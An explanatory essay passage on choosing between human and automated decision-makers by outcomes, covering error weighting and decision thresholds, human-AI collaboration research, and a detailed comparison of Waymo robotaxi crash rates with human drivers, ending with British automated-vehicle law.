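# Choosing between human and automated decision-makers by their outcomes, and who defines the best outcome

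## How outcomes can settle who should decide

One way to divide decisions between people and machines is to give each decision to whichever decision-maker is likely to produce the best outcome. That may be a person, an automated system, or a person advised by one. Hospitals face this choice when software can read a scan, courts when a formula can estimate how likely a defendant is to return for trial, and governments when a car can drive itself.

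Choosing decision-makers by their outcomes is appealing because it ignores rank and habit and doesn't presume that either people or machines are better at anything. But anyone who chooses this way has to know which decision-maker does better, and by whose measure. Research can go a long way towards finding out which does better once someone has picked an outcome measure (the quantity to compare, such as injury crashes per million miles driven). Collecting more data won't settle which measure to pick.

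### Clinicians against formulas

Researchers were making such comparisons long before AI. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study in which the sociologist Burgess forecast how 3,000 parolees would fare. Burgess took 21 facts about each parolee, such as the nature of the crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made forecasts. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the psychiatrists were slightly more accurate than the count at predicting success on parole and markedly worse at predicting failure. They also left a sizeable share of the cases undecided, while the count gave a forecast for every parolee.

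In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book reviewing about 20 published comparisons of statistical methods with clinicians' informal judgement. In every one, the statistical method did as well as the clinicians or better. Meehl had counted one study in the clinicians' favour, but its statistics turned out to be inflated. The clinicians often had more information. In a 1943 study by Sarbin, college counsellors predicted freshmen's grades using an interview, a personality inventory, several aptitude tests and an eight-page form about the student's life. The equation used only an aptitude score and the high school record. It predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

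The book upset many clinicians and prompted decades of further studies. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined their results in a meta-analysis and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. An earlier tally by Grove and Meehl, using a slightly different method, found that the formula did better in 64 studies, the clinician did better in 8, and the two were roughly level in 64. The researchers had hoped to find areas where clinicians excel, but those 8 studies had nothing obvious in common. Experience hardly improved clinicians' accuracy, and they did relatively worse when they had interview material to draw on.

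This is strong evidence about accuracy but weaker evidence about who should decide, because a hit rate, the share of forecasts that come true, treats every error alike. In the Burgess study, for example, a parole board that cared only about identifying likely successes had a slight reason to keep its psychiatrists, while a board worried about failures had a strong reason to replace them with the tally.

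### Putting a weight on errors

Two kinds of error are possible in any decision whether to act. A miss is a failure to act when action was needed, and a false alarm is action when it was not. The weight of a miss is the number of false alarms that one miss is as bad as, in somebody's judgement. With those terms one can write down what the rule tells people to minimise:

expected loss = (misses × weight of a miss) + (false alarms × weight of a false alarm)

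Giving a false alarm a weight of 1 is convenient because the loss is then measured in false alarms. Dividing the loss by the number of cases gives the average harm per case.

Suppose 10,000 people come for a check and 100 of them are ill. A doctor catches 80% of the ill and correctly clears 95% of the healthy, which leads to 20 misses and 495 false alarms. A machine catches 90% of the ill and correctly clears 90% of the healthy, which leads to 10 misses and 990 false alarms. The machine has 10 fewer misses but 495 more false alarms, so it is the better decision-maker only if one miss is worse than 49.5 false alarms.

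| One miss is as bad as | Doctor's loss | Machine's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 515 | 1,000 |
| 20 false alarms | 895 | 1,190 |
| 49.5 false alarms | 1,485 | 1,485 |
| 100 false alarms | 2,495 | 1,990 |

The doctor and the machine perform the same in every row, so whoever decides how much worse a missed illness is than a needless follow-up also decides which of them gets the job. Two hospitals could agree on every figure in the study and still choose differently, because one thinks a missed illness is 20 times as bad and the other thinks it is 100 times as bad.

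The top row shows plain accuracy, or hit rate. The doctor is right about 95% of the time and the machine 90%, but a clerk who told all 10,000 people that they were healthy would be right 99% of the time. Counting all errors as equal is itself a choice of weights, and a very odd one for a rare and serious illness.

The break-even figure of 49.5 also depends on how many of the people tested are ill. If 1,000 of the 10,000 were ill, the same doctor would miss 200 of them and raise 450 false alarms, while the same machine would miss 100 and raise 900. The machine would then be the better choice if a miss were more than 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm. So even for someone who gives a miss the same weight in both settings, the better choice could be the doctor for screening the general public and the machine in a specialist clinic.

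If one decision-maker makes fewer misses and fewer false alarms than the other, it has the lower expected loss however the two kinds of error are weighted. People who disagree about values can then still agree on who should decide. A real comparison is interesting largely because it can show whether this is the case.

### From a weight to a threshold

The same weight settles when to act on a single case. Take a patient who has the illness with probability *p*, and let a miss be as bad as *w* false alarms. Doing nothing carries an expected loss of *p* × *w*. Acting carries an expected loss of 1 − *p*, the chance that the alarm is false. Acting is better when *p* × *w* is larger than 1 − *p*, and rearranging gives the threshold:

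act when *p* is greater than 1 / (1 + *w*)

The threshold is 1/50, or 2%, with a weight of 49, 10% with a weight of 9, and 50% with a weight of 1. A doctor who thinks a missed cancer is 49 times as bad as an unneeded biopsy should therefore send patients for a biopsy at a 2% risk of cancer, even though this may look overcautious.

Medicine has reasoned like this for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), by Pauker and Kassirer, derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease, for cases where the doctor can order a test before deciding on treatment. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing above the upper one. The test is worth its risks only between the two.

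The weight has to account for the harm involved in even a correct decision to act. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives an example that assigns a harm to each of four results: 95 for a disease that goes undetected, 15 for one that doctors find and treat, 5 for an unneeded intervention, and 0 for leaving a healthy person alone. Acting on a sick patient reduces the harm by 95 − 15 = 80, and acting on a healthy one adds 5. The weight is therefore 80/5 = 16, and the threshold is 1/17, or about 6%. Someone who thought the unneeded intervention was twice as bad, at 10, would get a weight of 8 and a threshold of about 11%.

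Comparing a doctor with a machine is harder when the machine outputs a probability, because it then has no fixed rate of catching illness. Its 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity hold at one threshold, and if its operators lower that threshold, it will catch more of the ill but also flag more of the healthy. The relative weight given to missed illnesses and false alarms therefore matters twice, first when someone sets the threshold and again when someone scores the results. A study that uses different weights for these two steps can make a good predictor look bad. Doctors have thresholds too, though they seldom write them down, and even colleagues may use different ones.

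### Prediction and judgement

The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) divide the problem into prediction and judgement in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*. Prediction turns known information into new information, such as the chance that a mass in a patient's liver is malignant. Judgement is the work of finding out what each action would be worth in each situation, such as how good or bad it would be to do a biopsy, or to do nothing, if the mass is malignant, benign or only a flaw in the image. They also give the example of a bank that sees a suspicious card payment. If the bank knew that the payment was fraudulent, it would refuse it. Since it doesn't know, it has to consider how bad it is to turn away an honest customer and how bad it is to pay a thief.

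A prediction is useless without some judgement of the payoffs. In their model, a decision-maker can take a safe action with a known payoff, or a risky one that pays either more (*R*) or less (*r*). The world may be in either of two states. The decision-maker hasn't yet worked out what the risky action pays in either state, and knows only that the chance of the high payoff is *v* in each. The expected payoff of the risky action is then *vR* + (1 − *v*)*r* in both states, so even a perfect forecast of the state would not change the choice.

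In the worked example, the counts of misses and false alarms belong to prediction and the weight belongs to judgement. Better machines improve the counts. Agrawal and colleagues assume that only people can supply judgement, because an AI at the time had no way to work out a scale of values that exists in people's heads. This claim about what machines can do is the part of their argument most likely to become outdated. That may matter less than it seems, because a system that correctly guesses that a patient dreads surgery more than a late diagnosis has made a good prediction about weights that still belong to the patient.

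Bundorf and Polyakova (2024), in *Comment on Chapters 1 and 3*, discuss problems with two ways software might stand in for a patient's preferences. It could base its recommendations on what similar patients chose and how satisfied they were, as a shop does when it recommends products. This assumes the similar patients chose well, and plenty of evidence shows that people often don't. Or it could give the advice an expert would give, which replaces the patient's preferences with the expert's and treats all patients as if they wanted the same thing.

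Bundorf and Polyakova concede that the objection also applies to doctors, since a human expert is better here only to the extent that doctors fit their advice to the individual patient. Many patients also have no settled view of how they would trade one bad result against another until somebody helps them form one. In those cases there is no existing weight for a questionnaire or an algorithm to collect, and the person who leads the conversation has some influence over the weight the patient settles on.

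### Person, machine, or both

The comparison so far has been between a person alone and an AI system alone, but in practice a person can also decide with AI advice. A perfectly rational person who shares the goal would do at least as well with advice as either would alone, because they could follow good advice and ignore useless advice.

Real people are worse at ignoring advice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) compares the three arrangements by expected loss. It defines the benefit of advice as what the AI adds to what the person already knows, minus a penalty for using the advice badly. When the penalty is larger, the person would do better without the advice.

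They study the mistake of double counting. Suppose a patient has a 1% chance of a disease, and a test result multiplies the odds by 10, raising the chance to about 9%. The doctor then consults an AI system that uses only the same test result and also reports a tenfold increase in the odds. A doctor who treats this report as independent evidence multiplies by 10 again and arrives at about 50%. If the threshold for treatment is 20%, the advice leads the doctor to treat a patient they would otherwise have been right not to treat.

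In the model of Amin and colleagues, the best arrangement depends on how much the AI's information overlaps with the person's. If the overlap is small, a person with AI advice does best at first, and the AI alone does best once it is good enough. If the overlap is middling, advice from a weak AI makes people's decisions worse, so it is best to withhold it until the AI improves. If the overlap is large, giving the person advice is never best, and the best arrangement switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone. The AI alone eventually does best in all three cases, but this assumes that AI keeps improving while people get no better at using it, and people might learn. For now, there is reason not to assume that a person and an AI do better together than either would alone. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) cites a meta-analysis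 of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

Nor does one decision-maker have to take every case. An organisation can send each case to whichever has the lower expected loss on that kind of case. Suppose the 10,000 people in the worked example fall into routine cases and unusual ones, and that the errors divide like this:

| | Routine: misses | Routine: false alarms | Unusual: misses | Unusual: false alarms |
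|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 14 | 245 | 6 | 250 |
| Machine | 3 | 290 | 7 | 700 |

The totals are the same as before. But if the machine takes the routine cases and the doctor takes the unusual ones, there are 9 misses and 540 false alarms. That beats the machine alone on both counts, so no choice of weight could favour giving the machine every case. Compared with the doctor alone, it avoids 11 misses but adds 45 false alarms, which is better for anyone who thinks a miss is worse than about 4 false alarms. When the choice was between the machine alone and the doctor alone, that threshold was 49.5, so far fewer people will now prefer the doctor alone.

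The figures are invented, and they make the idea look better than it might in practice. If one decision-maker is better at every kind of case, there is no reason to divide the cases. Somebody also has to recognise the kind of case before it is decided, and to know how well each decision-maker does on that kind. Records may not reveal this, since nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Still, researchers have developed the approach considerably. In the literature on "learning to defer", an algorithm decides which cases to pass to a person. Guo and Spiess also describe work on when to call in a human reviewer if human effort is limited, and a result about people who hand over only some of their cases to a system. The best system for those cases may not be the one that performs best on its own, because it needs to be good at the cases it will get.

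### What happens to the person when the machine takes over

Every calculation so far treats the decision-makers' error rates as fixed, but people's error rates may vary. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) examines how a worker's effort changes when an organisation gives an AI the final say.

In a model by Athey and colleagues, a worker and an AI system each look for the best course of action. The AI finds the organisation's favourite option with some probability, without extra effort. The worker must make an effort to learn what the options are worth, and prefers a somewhat different one from the organisation's favourite. If the AI has the final say, the worker's findings matter only when the AI finds nothing. A better AI makes that less common, so the worker has less reason to try. Athey and colleagues call this falling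 "asleep at the wheel". It happens to a lesser degree even when the worker has the final say, because the AI may still find an option if the worker doesn't.

The effect can be large enough that a better AI leaves the organisation worse off. In the simplest version of their formula, suppose the worker's preferred option is worth 80% as much to the organisation as its own preferred option. With no AI, the worker searches hard and the organisation gets 0.80 of the best possible result. If an AI that finds the best option 37.5% of the time is put in charge, the worker searches so much less that the organisation gets 0.69. The AI has to succeed 75% of the time for the organisation to do as well as it did without one. Above that rate the organisation is better off with the AI, and a perfect AI should take over from the worker entirely.

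This gives an organisation a reason to leave people in charge "even if the AI can make a better decision than the human", as Athey put it to Miller (2020). The case for doing so is strongest when the worker wants roughly what the organisation wants and works much harder when given authority. If the worker's aims are far enough from the organisation's, the AI should have the final say, however little effort the worker then makes. The model also implies that an organisation may sometimes benefit from using a less reliable AI than it could build, because its staff would then stay alert.

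Athey and colleagues offer a theory and no measurements, so how much effort people withdraw in a clinic or the cab of a truck remains an open question. Still, the theory casts doubt on a common way of applying the rule. A doctor who catches 80% of ill patients was presumably responsible for the answer when that rate was measured, and may not catch 80% of what the machine misses after a year as its backup. A fair comparison would measure each arrangement as it would run in practice, with authority already handed over.

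In the model, "better" means better for the organisation, and the worker's different wishes are an obstacle. That seems right in the example Athey gave Miller, where hiring managers favour applicants who look like themselves and the owner wants to stop them. An AI trained without the bias would irritate such managers into reading every application, if only to argue for their own favourites. If the AI could overrule them, they would have little reason to read any. But if the owner were prejudiced and the manager resisted, the best arrangement under the same equations would be whichever one best overcame the manager's resistance.

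## Robotaxis against human drivers: what the crash rates show

Driving is a good first case because people and robotaxis (taxis without a driver) now do the same job on the same streets, and there are crash records for both. The main American robotaxi operator is Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, published a comparison of Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers.

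### From 1,692 reports to 64 crashes

The crash data for human drivers comes from police records, while the data for robotaxis comes from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator. Until the rules changed in June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact, including a case where a car scraped its underside as it turned into a car park. People don't call the police about a scrape like that, and they often don't report more serious crashes either. Over half of American crashes, and about a third of those with injuries, never reach police records.

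In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) had to find the robotaxi crashes that resembled those in police files. They began with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were updates or duplicates, and removing them left 977 incidents. They then dropped 239 that hadn't happened on a public road, weren't crashes, or happened while a person was driving. They also dropped two whose descriptions were too incomplete to judge, which left 736.

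The researchers read all 736 descriptions and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had carried no costly sensors and no company name. They looked at the type of impact, the damage, the injuries and the likely reason for any tow. They always counted a crash that set off an airbag, but usually didn't count one in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes, "maybe" for 79 and "no" for 577. When they counted every "maybe" as a "yes", the total was 159 crashes, or 22%.

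Of those 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymo cars, and 64 of these happened in driverless operation. Waymo was the only company that had published enough mileage to work out a rate. Its cars had driven about 50 million miles without a human driver, so 64 crashes comes to 1.28 per million miles. In the same urban areas and years, people drove about 222 billion miles and were involved in police-reported crashes 901,525 times, or 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, at 0.28 per million miles compared with 1.49 for human drivers.

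| | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate per million | Human rate per million | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin figure of 4% comes from IIHS's press release, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The paper's figure is 3%, apparently because of rounding. The difference hardly matters because the crash counts are so small. Waymo had 2 crashes, and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance, so one crash fewer would have put Waymo about 48% below the human rate.

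Waymo did more than half of its driving in Phoenix, while the human miles were mostly in Phoenix and Los Angeles. Weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove changes the overall difference from 68% to 67%, so the mix of cities doesn't explain the result. Waymo's results look weakest in San Francisco, though its rate of injury crashes there was still 76% lower than the human rate.

### How much depends on the researchers' judgement

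After the first round of exclusions, 372 of the driverless crashes Waymo had reported remained. The reasonable-person test determines how many of them count, which greatly affects the comparison with human drivers.

| Which of the 372 crashes count | Crashes | Rate per million miles | Compared with 4.06 for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" and "maybe" (the published result) | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
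| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The top row compares Waymo crashes as minor as scraped bumpers with human crashes reported to police, so it isn't a serious estimate. But it shows how a critic and a company could reach opposite conclusions from the same federal records. For Waymo's crash rate to match that of human drivers, about 203 of the 372 crashes would have to count. The researchers would then have wrongly dismissed about 139, which seems unlikely.

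Teoh and colleagues also checked their answers against the federal data, where they found signs of police involvement in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of the "no" crashes. They take this to mean their count is, if anything, too high. But the "no" group is so large that these percentages imply about 180 crashes with signs of police involvement, slightly more than the 159 they counted. The check suggests that they judged consistently, but it doesn't show that their count is too high.

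Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model apply a written reasonable-person test to the federal reports. On a comparable set of crashes, the model answered "yes" or "maybe" for 26.8%, compared with 21.6% for human readers. If Waymo's 64 crashes rose in the same proportion, to 79, its rate would be 61% below that of human drivers.

A more awkward problem is that the companies write the descriptions and leave things out. In 46% of the crashes where another part of the form named a police agency, the model in Jang's study returned "no" and the description didn't mention the police. The same happened with injuries in 7.5% of the crashes where one was recorded. Such omissions bias the result in Waymo's favour. Cruise, a rival then owned by General Motors, made a worse omission when it failed to fully report a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle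 had knocked into its path.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which as of September 2026 covered 271.3 million driverless miles through the end of June in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes with | Waymo rate per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
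| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

In a post on 24 September, Waymo said the first row amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The last row amounts to 55 fewer serious crashes, or about 3 instead of the 58 expected from the benchmark. There were 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 86% fewer that injured cyclists and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists.

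The benchmark uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding motorways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, which is the right unit because a crash between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the human total, while a crash between a robotaxi and a human driver adds only one to Waymo's. Nationally in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the first figure would therefore understate the human rate by about 40%.

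Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Crowded districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, so the benchmark also weights each part of a city by its share of Waymo's driving.

Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human injury rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and Waymo's would be 74% lower, not 82%. The correction is reasonable in principle, but it applies a national estimate to cities that may differ. Waymo doesn't make a similar correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, so it probably understates its advantage in those categories if people leave any of those crashes unreported.

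Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is almost the same as the 81% that Teoh and colleagues found in their IIHS study, but the underlying rates differ widely. Waymo's own injury crash rate of 0.67 is more than twice the study's 0.28, because Waymo counts every alleged injury, while the researchers left out crashes they thought nobody would report. Waymo's human benchmark is also about two and a half times as high as theirs, so the percentage reductions are nearly equal. The two analyses also cover different periods.

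Most of the remaining disagreement is about San Francisco. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 1.33 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix, the same as the IIHS figure, and 1.69 in Los Angeles, where the IIHS figure is 1.73. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is about 4.6 and the IIHS figure is 1.27. The IIHS researchers used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars mostly kept to the city itself. Waymo's benchmark is probably fairer because it follows the streets its cars use, so the 35% in the IIHS study probably understates the difference between Waymo's cars and human drivers.

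Still, a company that picks its own benchmark and outcome measures has a lot of freedom. In June 2025 Waymo (2025) changed the page to focus on the most severe outcomes, because minor damage matters less for safety and human records of it are poor. The figures for lesser crashes can still be downloaded. Unlike the point about records, the claim that minor damage matters less is a judgement about what to care about. Waymo made that judgement on the public's behalf, although most people would share it.

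### Motorways, empty cars and missing companies

Waymo's driverless cars didn't use motorways during the IIHS study, so the researchers excluded motorway crashes and miles from the human figures too. This compares both on the same kinds of road, but the result doesn't cover motorways, where 22% of human drivers' crashes happened. Waymo has since begun to drive on some motorways, but not yet enough to publish a comparison.

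The remaining roads also differed. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Slow traffic makes injuries less likely, which makes Waymo look safer. But city streets are also crowded, which causes more crashes per mile and makes human drivers elsewhere in the urban area look safer. Teoh and colleagues had no mileage data by speed limit, so they couldn't separate the two effects.

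Empty cars lower Waymo's injury rate. A car driven by a person always has at least one occupant who could be hurt, but 31 of the 64 robotaxis in the IIHS comparison had no one on board. Of those 31 crashes, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of crashes with passengers in the robotaxi. If crashes of empty robotaxis had injured people as often as crashes of occupied ones, Waymo's injury crash rate would have been about 66% below the human rate instead of 75%, counting crashes of unknown severity as injury crashes on both sides. Jang, who included other companies, estimates a larger effect, with empty cars accounting for about 42% of the gap between robotaxis and human drivers in the share of crashes that injure someone. Neither figure is exact, because cars with passengers may also take different routes at different times than empty ones.

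Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that its airbags go off whether or not the car is empty. The airbag argument is stronger, because airbag deployments show the same 82% reduction. Empty cars also may not distort the comparison at all. Having nobody in the car to get hurt is a real benefit, as long as the empty miles replace miles that a person would have driven.

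If robotaxi miles add to human-driven miles instead of replacing them, the benefit shrinks. Waymo says that overall traffic would have to grow by more than 80% before crashes rose, but that calculation isn't quite right. At 18% of the human injury rate, more than five robotaxi miles would have to replace each human mile to cancel the benefit. A robotaxi ride that replaces a train journey, however, adds some crash risk from the first mile. A per-mile rate doesn't distinguish between these cases, and Waymo doesn't publish how many of its miles are driven empty.

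Judging robotaxis as a whole requires mileage from companies other than Waymo. Of the 159 crashes that passed the reasonable-person test, 50 involved Cruise and 20 involved Zoox and others, but without mileage no one can tell whether those numbers are high or low. A company with a good record has more reason to publish its mileage than one with a bad record, so Waymo's result probably makes the industry look safer than it is. Jang works without mileage by comparing the share of each crash type within each group's crashes. The share of robotaxi crashes that involved no other vehicle was between a fifth and a little over half of the share among human drivers. This comparison shows how robotaxis crash but not how often, so a fleet with a reassuring mix of crashes could still have far too many.

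Both comparisons use the average driver as the benchmark, which includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. That makes sense for predicting what would happen if robotaxis replaced ordinary traffic, but it is a lower standard than the careful and competent driver of British law. On Waymo's figures, though, a driver would need to have less than a fifth as many injury crashes as average to match its cars. Modern safety features don't close the gap either. In an insurance study that Waymo cites, its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than the newest ones.

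The errors would have to be very large, and nearly all in the same direction, to overturn the finding that Waymo has a lower injury rate than human drivers on the city streets where it operates. Waymo's rates are lower for minor crashes, injuries and serious injuries alike, so people don't need to agree on how to weigh minor crashes against injuries to decide which crash record is better.

### Why deaths are harder to compare

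Many people care most about deaths, which are rare enough that even a dangerous fleet can drive a long way without causing one. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it is safe.

Suppose that driving causes *F* deaths per mile. The chance of covering *n* miles without a death is then (1 − *F*) multiplied by itself *n* times. If *F* is the human rate and that chance is only 5%, a fleet that does cover *n* miles without a death has shown, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher than the human one. Solving for *n* gives:

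*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*)

RAND used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that, a robotaxi fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. Over the same distance, human drivers would be expected to have about three deaths.

The arithmetic is right, and so is the rate for 2013, when 32,719 people died in about 3 trillion miles of driving. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives later rates of 1.13 deaths per 100 million miles for 2018 and 1.34 for 2022, and the 2022 rate would cut the distance to 224 million miles. The rate also includes motorways, lorries and motorcycles all over the country, and it counts people killed, whereas robotaxi comparisons count vehicles involved. The IIHS data are a closer match. In 222 billion miles, 4,895 vehicles driven by people were in fatal crashes,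 which is 2.2 per 100 million miles.

The calculation can also allow for deaths. Each one raises the number of miles needed:

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed at RAND's rate (1.09) | At the 2022 rate (1.34) | At the IIHS urban rate (2.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 224 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 354 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 470 million | 286 million |
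| 3 | 711 million | 579 million | 352 million |

The first two columns of miles treat each fatal crash as one death.

Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles of the IIHS study. Human drivers would have had about 1.1 over that distance, so a fleet no safer than people had a one in three chance of having none. By June 2026 the fleet had driven 271 million miles, just short of RAND's original threshold, which applies only to a fleet with no deaths. At millions of miles a week, it must have passed that distance since.

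Waymo doesn't list fatal crashes separately, but the "serious injury or death" row on its page includes them. That row has roughly three crashes, so Waymo has had at most about three fatal ones, unless a police report is still missing. At the IIHS urban rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over the same distance. If Waymo had none or one, its rate is lower than the human one with 95% confidence. If it had two or three, its record looks better but could still be luck. The urban rate also includes faster roads than Waymo mostly uses, so six may be too high.

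How to count a fatal crash isn't obvious either. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a car in Dallas struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. Police data count human-driven cars in the same position, so leaving out the Waymo would bias the comparison, even though few people would blame it. Waymo's published figures don't include this crash anyway, because they run only through June and cover five other cities.

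Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers is harder than showing that it is no worse. If the fleet's true death rate were 20% below the human one, Kalra and Paddock calculate that it would take about 5 billion miles to show it, and 11 billion to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For injuries, which are some 70 times as common, the 11 billion falls to 161 million, a distance Waymo has already covered. If anything, these distances are too short, because the calculations treat the human rate as known and fixed. Waymo's total also combines miles driven by many versions of its software, and the latest version has a much shorter record than the fleet.

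RAND concluded that no company could prove its cars safe, as measured by deaths, by test-driving them before release. Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths alone and says it will do so later. Meanwhile, it points to a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its system avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but the simulation is Waymo's own.

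### What a crash rate leaves out

Crash rates don't count a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine without touching anything. In 2023 the San Francisco Fire Department complained of dozens of incidents in which driverless cars had got in its crews' way. Cruise disputed the most serious allegation, that two of its cars had delayed an ambulance carrying a patient who later died. On its page, Waymo discusses unexpected stops only as a crash risk, and says its figures include any collision with a stopped Waymo, just as the human figures include collisions with stopped cars. That is a fair answer about collisions, but neither figure includes delays to fire crews. Waymo's figure also leaves out crashes between two other cars when one swerves around a stationary robotaxi, because nothing touches the Waymo.

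Waymo's injury rate only partly measures passengers' safety because it covers everyone involved in a crash, and federal reports record the worst injury in a crash but not how many people were hurt. The closest measure of the risk to passengers is the rate of crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo itself, which is 95% below the human benchmark.

Passengers also face dangers other than crashes. In San Francisco in 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo and pestered the woman inside for her phone number while the car waited. A human driver might have driven away, but human drivers can also harass passengers. Waymo points to the trained support staff riders can contact, and in Nashville it lets teenagers aged 13 and over ride alone on an account linked to a parent's or guardian's. It hasn't published a rate of assaults or harassment to compare with that of ordinary taxis, so either could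 be safer in this respect.

Total injuries can also fall while some people become less safe. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 90 car occupants and 10 cyclists a year, and robotaxis would injure 20 car occupants and 15 cyclists. Injuries would fall by 65% overall, but 50% more cyclists would be hurt. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether gains to one group can make up for losses to another, which can't be determined from crash rates.

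There is little sign that Waymo's cars crash with cyclists more often than human drivers do. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of such crashes was 19% higher, but there were only three of them, so the true rate could be anywhere from 62% lower than the human rate to almost four times as high. Waymo's much larger record has 9 crashes that injured cyclists, compared with 65 expected from the benchmark.

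The gains are uneven, however. Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, 96% fewer than the 404 expected of human drivers, but 88 rear-end injury crashes, only 48% fewer than the expected 169. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and in the IIHS study the robotaxi was usually the car in front. The reduction in airbag crashes was also uneven. Crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo were 95% less frequent than expected, but those that set one off only in another vehicle were 56% less frequent, at about 0.24 per million miles instead of 0.55. Airbags are a crude measure of harm, because they often don't deploy in a car hit from behind even if its passengers are hurt. But people outside the robotaxi, who didn't choose to ride in it, seem to have gained less than those inside.

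Waymo reports its results by city, type of crash and type of road user, but not by age, so parents can't tell whether its cars have improved safety as much for children as for adults. Federal investigators are looking into a crash in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries.

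## Who sets the standard for driving: a British statute, a German commission and a worldwide survey

Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than the average driver does on the same streets. Whether that is good enough depends on how safe people expect a driver to be and whose expectations count. In Britain, Parliament has set a standard in law and left ministers to fill in the detail. The German government put the question to a commission of experts. Researchers surveyed millions of people online about crash dilemmas.

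### Two aims in British law

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the Secretary of State for Transport can authorise vehicles to drive themselves in Great Britain, but must first publish a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that their use makes roads safer than they would otherwise be.

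A fleet could meet one aim and miss the other. Suppose average drivers have 3 injury crashes per million miles, careful drivers have 1, and a robotaxi fleet matches the careful drivers. Over 10 million miles, the fleet has 10 crashes. If average drivers would otherwise have driven those miles, the fleet prevents 20 crashes. But if its passengers would otherwise have taken the train for 8 million of those miles, the fleet replaces only 2 million miles of human driving, which would have caused 6 crashes, so the fleet adds 4. A fleet with 2 crashes per million miles would make the roads safer wherever it replaced average drivers, but it would be less safe than careful drivers.

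Before ministers put the statement to Parliament, they must consult groups that represent the industry, road users and road safety. Both Houses must approve the first statement. A later revision takes effect after 40 days unless either House votes against it, so a future minister could rewrite the principles, within the two aims, with much less debate.

### Three standards for the same car

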